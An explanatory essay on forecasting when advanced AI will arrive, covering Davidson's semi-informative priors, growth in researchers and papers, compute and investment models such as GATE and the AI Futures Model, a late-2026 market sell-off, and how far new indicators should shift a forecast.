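He considers all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks reasonable people's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

### Each rise in effort as an attempt

AGI seems more likely to be developed in a year when thousands of people work on AI than in a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, where a researcher-year is one person's research for one year.

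He has two reasons for measuring increases in research effort as percentages. First, under the idea production function, each 1% rise in cumulative effort improves the technology by about the same percentage. Second, his uncertainty about how much effort AGI needs spans several orders of magnitude. If every researcher-year had the same chance of success, exponential growth in effort would concentrate most of the probability in a few decades, which would imply much more knowledge about the date than anyone had in 1956.

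When effort has grown at a steady rate g for long enough, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, and:

trials per year = ln(1 + g) / ln(1.01)

The first-trial probability has to change too, because a 1% rise in effort shouldn't have the same chance of success as a whole year. Davidson sets it so that a field growing at an ordinary rate gets the same forecast as in the calendar-year version. His ordinary rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. A field growing at that rate completes 4.23 trials a year. The 299 in the calendar-year formula therefore becomes 299 × 4.23, or about 1,265, and f falls to about 1/1,266. If t is the number of trials per year:

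chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 = 16t / (80t + 1,265)

The table applies this formula to three of the current indicators. Like Davidson's calculations, it assumes a constant growth rate since 1956.

| Growth rate taken from | g | Trials per year | Chance of AGI, 2020–2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's ordinary field | 4.3% | 4.2 | 4.2% |
| AI Index publications, 2024 | 6.3% | 6.1 | 5.6% |
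| NeurIPS attendance, 2019–2025 | 12.5% | 11.8 | 8.6% |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2026 | 42% | 35.2 | 13.8% |

The number of trials per year varies almost sixfold across the three indicators, but the probability varies only about 2.5-fold, because faster growth adds trials to the past as well as the future, and all the past trials failed. The probability can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high the growth rate is.

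Six of the 16 years have now passed. If no existing system meets Davidson's definition, the chance for the remaining ten years is 10t / (80t + 1,265), which is three-eighths lower in every row. The three indicators then give 3.5%, 5.4% and 8.6%.

The last row can't describe what actually happened, since growth of 42% a year from 1956 to 2020 would have multiplied the number of researchers by more than five billion. A more realistic version assumes growth of 11% a year up to 2026 and the indicator's rate after that. The chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036 is then 4.2% with the publications rate, 5.2% with the attendance rate and 11% with the submissions rate. But ten years of 42% growth would still multiply the number of researchers by 33, turning the 309,000 people who had a computer science paper on arXiv in 2025 into about ten million.

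Cumulative effort also responds slowly to a change in growth. If yearly effort jumps by 42% after a long period of 11% growth, the cumulative total rises by only 14% that year. The year then counts as about 13 trials, up from 10.5 the year before, rather than the 35 in the table.

### Davidson's growth figures and results

Davidson found no source that reported the growth in AI researchers directly, so he collected substitutes, which ranged from 3% to 21% a year:

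| Measure | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| AI publications in OECD data, most recent ten years | 3% |
| AI publications in OECD data, 1980–2019 | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed papers in the 2019 AI Index, 20-year average | 11.4% |
| 22,400 published researchers in 2019, assuming 10 in 1956 | 13% |
| Tencent's 2017 estimate of 200,000 researchers, assuming 10 in 1956 | 17% |
| Attendance at the largest conferences, 2011–2018 | 21% |

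He preferred the AI Index figure and used 11% in his central estimate. His best-known result for researchers is therefore based on a count of papers. This was a reasonable substitute for a count of researchers at the time, because the numbers of AI papers and authors grew at nearly the same rate until 2025.

Davidson's results for 2036 depend on both the growth rate and the calendar-year value of f that he started from:

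| Growth in researchers, g | f = 1/1,000 | f = 1/300 | f = 1/100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not used (calendar years) | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% |
| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% |

At 11% growth, varying f across Davidson's preferred range changes the answer by a factor of four. With f at 1/300, varying the growth rate g across the full range in his sources changes it by slightly less. A forecaster who estimated g carefully but guessed f would still have most of the uncertainty.

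The ordinary growth rate is also open to dispute. Some fields Bloom and colleagues studied grew by as much as 8.6% a year. If that is the benchmark, AI's 11% is less unusual and the central estimate falls from 7.9% to 5.1%. Halving the measured growth of AI research, from 11% to about 5.5%, would have the same effect.

For the final estimate, Davidson combined the calendar-year and researcher versions with one based on computing power, and gave 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI was about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and about 20% by 2100. If we assume that AGI hasn't arrived by 2025, the 8% falls to 4.6%.

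These probabilities are low by current standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. The most recent large expert survey in the review had a median of 2047. Definitions of AGI differ, but most of the gap probably comes from evidence about capability, which Davidson deliberately left out.

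### Start dates, first trials and comparison groups

A later regime start raises the forecast because it counts fewer past failures to build AGI. One candidate is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. With that start, Davidson's central estimate for researchers rises from 8% to 10%. His high estimate, which combines f = 1/100 with 16% growth, rises from 15% to 25%. The start date therefore matters most to people who already thought AGI was fairly easy, because past failures lower their estimates the most.

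One could also start the count in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. That reduces the calendar-year estimate to 0.22%. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the estimate rises to about 3%. An earlier start hardly changes the researcher version, because there were no AI researchers before 1940.

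One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's report, commented that there is no clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability, and called the approach "useless".

Davidson accepts that research is not really a series of independent attempts. He thinks a forecaster can instead choose a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take. Setting f at 1/300 then means a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years, a figure people can judge without imagining a first attempt.

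He also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. If the 25% for the first hundred years stays fixed, requiring two achievements raises the calendar-year estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. Success becomes less likely in the first decades and more likely later. The changes are modest, so the reply works fairly well as a defence of the formula, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 25% and some other figure.

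That choice depends on the comparison groups, and other technologies belong to those groups along with AGI. A comment on Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, lists mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate ten-year forecasting as other candidates. If each of them gets the same f as AGI, the method could predict a very large number of transformative inventions.

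Davidson uses this problem to set an upper limit on f. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies, and we expect fewer than one of them every 20 years, f should be below about 1/100. He puts little trust in the exact number, partly because it depends on which technologies someone chooses to list.

### Do all researchers count equally?

Davidson's formula counts a first-year student and the inventor of a new network design as contributing the same amount of effort. He would have preferred to adjust for researcher quality, but he couldn't do so with his sources.

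Some differences between researchers cancel out. If newcomers contribute half as much as experienced colleagues and the field grows at a steady rate, newcomers remain a constant share of researchers, so effective effort grows as fast as the head count. Duplicated work also cancels out if it is equally common in other fields, because it reduces the number of useful trials both in AI and in the ordinary field that Davidson uses to set f.

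A continuing decline in the average researcher's contribution lowers the forecast probability of AGI. If the number of researchers grows by 12.5% a year while their average contribution falls by 4% a year, effective effort grows by only 8% a year. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 would then be 6.6%, compared with 8.6% without the decline.

There is little evidence on whether the average researcher's contribution is falling. Fractional output per author on arXiv has stayed roughly steady, but papers are a poor measure of contribution, and the leading systems may depend mostly on a few thousand researchers at companies that publish little. If so, g should be the growth rate of those companies' research staff, which could be much higher or lower than that of the field.

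Davidson also mentions that fast growth in the number of researchers is itself evidence that earlier research went well, and that ignoring this is a drawback of his model. This matters in practice because conference attendance has mostly risen after breakthroughs. A forecaster who raises an estimate because of a breakthrough, and raises it again because the breakthrough attracted many new researchers, may be counting the same event twice.

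### Papers written with AI

If AI tools raise the number of papers per person, a forecaster who takes g from a paper count will set it too high. In mathematics, higher output per author accounted for a third of the growth in arXiv submissions between September 2025 and September 2026. If the same were true of NeurIPS, a 42% rise in submissions would mean about 26% more authors, and the 13.8% in the table of indicators would fall to 12.0%. The correction is small because the formula depends on the logarithm of growth. The correction does not account for resubmissions or for people who became authors only because AI made it easy.

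Removing the extra papers isn't always right, though. An AI agent that designs and runs a useful experiment adds to research effort, and a forecaster should want to include that. But a plausible paper with nothing new in it raises the count by just as much without adding to research effort.

The RAND review lists four human authors, but language models did most of the drafting while people directed, checked and revised the text. The review would add four to a count of researchers and one to a count of papers, but neither count would measure how much work the models did.

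### When AI systems do the research

More recent models include AI labour as a separate variable. One example is Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, the period between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. The model divides research into many tasks. As AI systems improve, they take over more of these tasks, and human researchers move to the ones that remain. The combined labour of people and AI, along with computing power, then further improves software and chips.

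A simplified version shows why this breaks the link between people and effort. Assume that research consists of equally large tasks, all of them necessary, and that AI does a share a of them without using any human time. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and research output is multiplied by:

1 / (1 − a)

This multiplier can go into Davidson's earlier formula. In the table below, the number of human researchers grows by 11% a year throughout, and AI takes over its share of the tasks at the start of 2027. The calculation assumes that no AGI exists by the end of 2026.

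| Share of research tasks done by AI | Effective research labour | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | ×1 | 5.0% |
| 50% | ×2 | 7.2% |
| 90% | ×10 | 13% |
| 99% | ×100 | 21% |

Every row has the same number of people, so conference attendance could be identical even if effective labour differed by a factor of 100.

The table probably overstates the effect of additional labour. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so a hundredfold increase in labour without more computing would produce less than a hundredfold increase in research. But the method also ignores capability, and AI that could do 99% of research tasks would be strong evidence that AGI was close. The 21% in the last row is therefore much too low as an overall forecast.

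The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published at the end of 2025, divides research labour into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Coding labour, human and AI, combines with computing power to determine how many experiments a leading developer can run. Research taste determines how much progress the developer gets from them. AI can therefore take over most of the coding while people still make the important research decisions, in which case progress speeds up less than if AI did both.

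The AI Futures Model represents a leading developer, not the whole field. If attendance at NeurIPS doubled because more students and recruiters came, nothing in the model would change. Giving the developer's existing staff a much better coding agent would change the forecast, even with no new hires.

Forecasters using models of this kind would benefit most from knowing what share of the research inside the leading companies is done by AI. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also think that the companies can measure this best, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be much less reliable. Paper counts are one such signal. They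 may rise when AI does more research, but they also rise when it only does more of the writing.

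## How do forecasts use investment?

Forecasters mostly use investment to estimate how much computing power AI developers will have. The models described here use the cost of training runs, spending on chips and data centres, or company revenue as inputs, and none uses venture funding. If that spending stopped growing, advanced AI might arrive about two or about eight years later, depending mainly on whether researchers can keep improving software without more computing power.

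### From money to capability

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, describes in detail how investment leads to AI capability. The money first buys chips. Epoch AI's benchmark is Nvidia's H100, which costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10^22 calculations a year, or 10^18 a year per dollar. Large data centres get less computing per dollar because they also need cooling, power supplies, fast connections between chips and specialised staff. When the whole industry expands at once, suppliers struggle to keep up, so each extra dollar buys less computing than the last.

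Forecasters adjust this computing power for software efficiency and call the result effective computing:

effective computing bought = spending × H × S

H is the number of calculations a year that one dollar buys, and S is the number of calculations older software would need to match one calculation today. Better chips help only new purchases, but better software also improves the chips a company already owns. Research raises both H and S. Epoch AI models this effect with an idea production function that uses research spending instead of the number of researchers.

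Developers then divide their computing between training models and running them. Letting a model work for longer can make up for less training, up to a point. Epoch AI assumes that using 10 to 100 times more computing to run a model can replace a tenfold increase in training computing. A forecast based only on the largest training run could therefore miss some of the gains from reasoning models.

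Capability lags spending because a company that raises money today still has to obtain chips, run experiments and train a model. Forecasting models often leave out this delay. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the effect of computing as immediate, although it acknowledges that the effect isn't.

### Which money each model counts

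Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known early forecast that uses investment. Cotra used comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, and then estimated when a developer could afford it. Spending was one of four main components, along with the computing required, its price and progress in algorithms. According to Epoch AI, Cotra also allowed a 10% chance that all the comparisons greatly underestimate the computing required.

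In Cotra's report, spending means what a developer would pay for the computing in one training run. A rise in venture funding would affect the forecast only if it made a larger run affordable.

Cotra's spending forecast was fairly accurate, but that wasn't enough to produce a reliable date, and hers now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the forecasts by Cotra and Davidson with later data. Effective computing had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had expected. They were close on spending and on the price of computing. The main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which tripled each year instead of growing by 30%. That accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. With the newer growth rates, the median date in Davidson's 2023 version of the model moves from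 2043 to 2030, though nobody knows yet whether 2030 is right.

*GATE* calculates investment within the model. An imaginary planner decides how much to spend on chips, chip factories, data centres and research to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Automation raises economic output, which leaves more to invest in further automation. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much computing automation requires, which tends to reduce investment. The closest real-world equivalent to the model's investment figure is capital expenditure plus research spending. But the model is a poor guide to what nervous investors will do, because its planner invests for the good of society.

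In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue as a sign of capability. Their update to the AI Futures Model relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and so far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess how much revenue a company would have on reaching "Automated Coder", AI that the company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

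At the index's recent pace of about 15 points a year, that relationship implies tenfold revenue growth every year. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow soon, so their central estimates use fivefold to sevenfold annual growth. The choice of growth rate makes a moderate difference. If Automated Coder hypothetically corresponded to 20 times today's revenue, a company would reach that level in 1.3 years at tenfold growth, 1.5 years at sevenfold and 1.9 years at fivefold.

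Revenue is an imperfect sign of capability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A developer could raise its revenue by moving chips from research to serving customers, which would probably slow its research. Lifland and colleagues combine the revenue method with two others and give the most weight to how much AI speeds up coding.

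| Model | Money it uses |
| --- | --- |
| Cotra (2020) | Cost of the computing for a large training run |
| *GATE* | Spending on chips, chip factories and data centres, plus research spending |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's spending on computing for training and experiments |
| Lifland and colleagues | The leading developer's revenue, as a sign of capability |

### If spending stops growing

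Suppose that spending on computing grows 2.5 times a year and that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before. The computing that developers buy then grows 3.5 times a year (2.5 × 1.4), close to the recent growth rate of the world's AI capacity. If spending goes flat, it grows only 1.4 times a year. The time it takes to reach T times today's level is:

years = ln T / ln(yearly growth factor)

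| Threshold, compared with today | Spending keeps growing | Spending grows for 3 years, then goes flat | Spending is flat from now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 6.8 years |
| 100 times | 3.7 years | 5.5 years | 13.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.5 years | 12.4 years | 20.5 years |

A slowdown in spending delays distant thresholds more than near ones. If spending goes flat after three years, developers will already have passed the tenfold level, but they will reach the 1,000-fold level almost seven years late.

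A short interruption in spending growth matters much less than a permanent one. If spending stays flat for one year and then grows 2.5 times a year again, developers reach each later threshold about nine months late. If spending halves for a year before growth resumes, the delay is about 15 months.

Chips that companies already own also reduce the effect. After several years of 3.5-fold growth, the latest year's purchases make up about 70% of all installed computing. If spending then stopped growing and nobody retired old chips, the installed total would still double in the first year and grow by 70% in the second. Even if spending halved, the total would grow by 50% in the first year.

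These figures leave out gains in software efficiency. The next table assumes that efficiency triples each year, the rate Astral Codex Ten reports, while spending is growing. It sets the threshold at 1,000 times today's effective compute.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective computing | Time to reach 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending keeps growing | 10.5 times | 2.9 years |
| Spending is flat, software improves as before | 4.2 times | 4.8 years |
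| Spending is flat, software slows in proportion to computing | 1.9 times | 10.9 years |

The delay is about two years if software keeps improving at the same rate, and eight if it doesn't. The last row follows the reasoning of Whitfill and colleagues, who assume that progress in software depends on the computing available for experiments. They also assume that METR's time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective computing. Together, these assumptions give a simple rule:

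growth rate of the time horizon = c × growth rate of research computing

Here c is a constant estimated from past data. Halving the growth rate of computing therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. In the example, slowing from 3.5-fold to 1.4-fold growth cuts the logarithmic growth rate of computing to 27% of what it was. A time horizon that used to double every 7 months would then take about 26 months to double.

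Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family's developers used nearly the same methods to train models of different sizes. The time horizon, which the researchers mostly estimated from benchmark scores, rose roughly linearly with training compute on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models.

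The test supports the link between training compute and time horizons, but it doesn't show that software progress needs growing amounts of compute for experiments. Whether the delay is two years or eight depends on that assumption.

### Can spending keep growing?

Spending can't grow 2.5-fold every year for long. At that rate, a yearly budget of $100 billion would reach almost $10 trillion in five years, about a third of the annual output of the US economy. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that growth in the inputs to AI must slow around the end of the decade, so either advanced AI arrives before then or the chance that it arrives in any given year begins to fall. The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

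The yearly chance of advanced AI would fall if spending stopped growing, because effective computing would grow more slowly. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much effective computing advanced AI needs, and gives a 10% chance to each of the next several tenfold increases. While effective computing grows 10.5 times a year, the chance of advanced AI is about 10% each year. Once spending stops growing, the chance falls to about 6% a year if software keeps improving as before, and to under 3% if software slows too. The resulting timeline has much of its probability before 2030 and a long tail afterwards.

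Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. Their model predicts that AI will have a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The dates depend on one company's plans in 2025 and a seven-month doubling time, so the size of the delay is more useful than the dates.

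One reply is that revenue can replace investors' money. If a developer spent three times its revenue on computing, and revenue grew fivefold a year while spending grew 2.5-fold, revenue would cover the spending after about 19 months. A comment on the blog Second Thoughts notes that revenue at the leading laboratories has exceeded the prediction in the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

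But revenue can't grow that fast for long either. If it grew fivefold each year, annual revenue of $50 billion would pass $6 trillion in three years. Revenue could therefore postpone the slowdown by a few years, but only a much larger economy could prevent it. Epoch AI includes that possibility in *GATE*, where automation increases the economic output that pays for more computing.

A second reply is that software can keep getting more efficient after spending stops growing. This reply is weaker if the efficiency gains depend on computing power, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the past gain did.

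AI-assisted research is a bigger challenge to the argument. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI doubled only the rate of software progress, efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective computing would then grow 12.6 times a year with flat spending, faster than the 10.5 times in the original example.

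METR's estimate doesn't show that this would happen, because Anthropic's computing was probably growing too. It leaves open how much AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have shown whether computing was one of them. Whitfill and colleagues' main model doesn't answer this question either, because it assumes that computing is the only limit on software progress.

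Naam is more sceptical about the pace of progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam and METR looked at different companies and measured different things, so both could be right.

Spending growth will almost certainly slow within several years, but capability growth might not. Forecasters who think research needs ever more computing have good reason to expect the chance of advanced AI arriving in a given year to peak around 2030, while those who expect AI to do most of the research have much less reason to expect that peak.

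### The sell-off of late 2026

Spending could also fall suddenly. Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% and the Nasdaq index fell 17.9% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026). Seven leading US technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in about six weeks (The Standard, *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*, 2026). Quarterly venture totals had already been falling since their record at the start of the year.

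Some of the causes of falling AI share prices could also directly reduce the supply of computing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that shares fell after US voters backed limits on data centres. High interest rates have also made it harder to borrow for AI projects, according to Head Topics' *AI Stocks Slide as Nvidia Rally Fades, Investors Await Fed Inflation Data*.

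Nvidia's share price also moved for reasons that had little to do with the pace of AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November and returned on 23 November, and the shares rose 31.5% on the day of his return. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* reports that they had lost much of that gain by 25 November.

How a sell-off affects AI timelines depends on how a forecaster uses investment. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because it reflects bets by informed people with something to lose. On that view, a sell-off is some evidence that these people have become less optimistic. But investors bet on profits, and AI can improve quickly while competition or high costs keep profits low. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic came out during the sell-off, so the technical evidence conflicted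 with the financial evidence.

For a forecaster who treats investment as money for computing, share prices matter only if they change what companies can spend. Anthropic raised $91 billion when it went public on 19 November. Its shares fell below their initial price within days, but the company still has the money. Trackers that exclude listed companies won't count this sum, though it is nearly as large as Anthropic's venture funding for the first nine months of the year.

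### What a bust would stop

Projects that depend on new loans or share sales would probably stop first. These include data centres not yet under construction and start-ups that will soon need another funding round. Companies such as CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips and rents out access to them, are also exposed. The European Central Bank has warned that debt in the AI industry is hard to see, partly because the companies own shares in and have made commitments to each other. One company's failure could therefore reduce spending at several others.

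Completed data centres would probably keep running, because their owners have already paid most of the cost. Laboratories with plenty of cash could also keep training models, although they might postpone their largest runs.

Large listed companies could keep buying computing with the profits from their other businesses, but probably not at the recent rate of growth. Suppose their available cash grows by 20% a year, they spend a constant share of it on computing, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. The amount of computing they buy would then grow 1.68 times a year. It would reach 1,000 times today's level in about 13 years, compared with five and a half if spending kept growing at the recent rate and over 20 if spending stopped growing.

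The usual comparison is with the dot-com crash. The Nasdaq fell by almost 80% between March 2000 and October 2002, and venture funding collapsed. Telecoms companies that had borrowed heavily to build networks, such as WorldCom, went bankrupt. But internet use kept growing, and other companies could buy the unused cables cheaply. Amazon survived, and Google grew through the slump.

AI would probably survive a crash much as the internet did, with existing models still in use. There is less reason to think that AI timelines would hold. The internet could keep spreading over cables already in the ground, whereas recent AI progress has depended on more computing every year. Chips also lose value faster than cables. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year, a dollar buys more than five times as much computing after five years.

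However, a bust could make computing cheaper for anyone who still had money, which would partly offset the fall in spending. If chip prices fell by 30%, each dollar would buy about 1.4 times as much computing, a gain equal to a normal year of improvement.

Some published timelines do not allow for a bust. The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Less than two months before the sell-off began, Halstead also noted that the model's input data dated from the previous December and that his own expectations for capital expenditure had risen since then.

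A forecaster can account for a possible bust separately. Suppose the chance of advanced AI by 2031 is 50% without a bust and 20% with a long one, and the chance of a long bust is 30%. The combined forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. A one-year bust would lower the forecast much less.

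## How much should a new figure change a forecast?

A new figure for attendance, papers or venture funding should usually change the probabilities in an AI timeline by a few percentage points at most, and often not at all. Forecasters who publish their reasons rarely use these figures and mostly revise their dates after seeing what new models can do.

### What has moved published timelines

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains a large revision made in April. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for Automated Coder, the coding milestone in the group's model, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

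Most of their reasons concerned METR's time horizon. The newest models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and growth was faster on METR's revised tasks than on the old ones. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one.

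By a rough calculation, the faster doubling rate mattered more than the lower requirement. The longest 80% horizon that April was about 1.5 hours. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes 12 doublings, which is 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year saves only another 6 months. Together the two changes save 24 months, but Kokotajlo's own median moved by about 18 because his model is more complicated than this calculation.

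The group also mentioned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. Events were also unfolding at about 65% of the speed in the group's scenario *AI 2027*, and some company researchers whom the forecasters respect still expected AI to automate AI research soon.

In August, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates only slightly earlier, but their main evidence was now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 at Automated Coder, with the quantity (uplift − 1) doubling every 5 months. It has to rise from 1 to 19, so:

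time to Automated Coder = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months

That points to May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would move the date up to late 2027. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest believable value, the date would be spring 2030. A better measurement of how much AI helps programmers could therefore move this forecast by about two years.

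| Evidence mentioned | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizon | Main evidence | Yes |
| Coding uplift | Minor | Main evidence |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes |
| Progress compared with *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes |
| Other researchers' views | Yes | Yes |
| Capital expenditure | No | Once |
| Conference attendance, paper counts or venture funding | No | No |

Forecasts from larger groups have changed less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that runs up to 10, with the same people's answers nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The average for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, rose from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their answer by a point or less.

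The median expert on this panel gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100 and, if so, expects it by 2050. The institute also asked about METR's time horizon to gauge near-term progress. The institute does not tie the upward shift to particular evidence, so the panel is a weaker guide to what changes people's minds than the AI Futures Project is.

Estimates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, have changed much more. Sarma and colleagues report that they went from about 50 years away to about five. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022.

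An older pair of surveys is a useful test of attendance as an indicator, because the respondents were conference authors. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared answers from 2016 and 2019. Attendance at the last NeurIPS before each survey more than doubled, from 3,852 to 8,648, but the year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved only from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change that size could be chance in so small a group.

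The same researchers did change their forecasts for particular abilities. In 2016 they expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language processing may explain the change. The two surveys defined human-level AI slightly differently, but the contrast fits the recent revisions, which also followed what AI systems could do.

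### Asking a crowd to forecast the indicators

Some projects ask people to predict the indicators themselves. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict worldwide private investment in AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected it to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, or about 12% growth a year.

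Investment probably passed that level five years early. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that private AI investment grew 127.5% in 2025. If the series the panel was forecasting grew at the same rate, it reached about $296 billion that year. Correcting for 3% inflation would lower this only to $287 billion.

A few very large deals explain much of the miss. Hauerhof and Sandberg (2026), writing for S&P Global, report that AI investment rose from $109 billion to $235 billion in 2025, and attribute 82% of the increase to rounds of at least $1 billion. Smaller rounds contributed only about 21 percentage points of the 115% growth. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024) warns that interest rates and market sentiment can also move investment for reasons unrelated to AI. The experts' large error on funding is therefore only weak evidence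 that they misjudged AI progress.

The panel's forecast of capability also looks too low, and that error is more informative. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would pass 3.4 hours about two weeks later.

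CSET's *Future Indices* (2020) breaks a scenario into measurable series and has a crowd forecast each one. Anyone can check a forecast of the number of submissions a year later, unlike a claim that "AI is advancing quickly". Metaculus users have also forecast counts of AI preprints.

One simple way to combine the forecasts is to score each series and average the scores. Each score is the crowd's forecast minus the trend, divided by the usual forecasting error. If the crowd expects 36,000 submissions, the trend points to 33,000, and the usual error is 6,000, submissions score +0.5. If computing capacity scores +1 and venture funding −0.3, the average is +0.4.

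This kind of index can be precise and still be weak evidence about the scenario. Even if the crowd predicts every series perfectly, someone still has to decide how strongly each one is connected with faster progress. Weighting them equally assumes that submissions are as informative as computing capacity, which is hard to defend.

AI Futures Project does something similar when it grades *AI 2027* against events. In August, its forecasters estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Their largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, although they thought AI had become much more prominent. Either public interest stayed flat while capability rose, or the survey measured interest badly.

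There is little evidence on whether adding indicators makes a timeline more accurate. Twelve experts who rated research topics for Gruetzemacher and colleagues in 2020 put checking past forecasts among the highest priorities. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues still list a shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

### An update in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update once a forecaster has decided how informative an observation is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, and:

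new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratios and probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% probability to a fast scenario, in which advanced AI arrives within five years, and 60% to a slower one. The odds on the fast scenario are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Submissions to ICLR then triple. If the forecaster thinks tripling was 1.25 times as probable in the fast scenario as in the slower one, the odds rise to 0.83, or a probability of about 45%.

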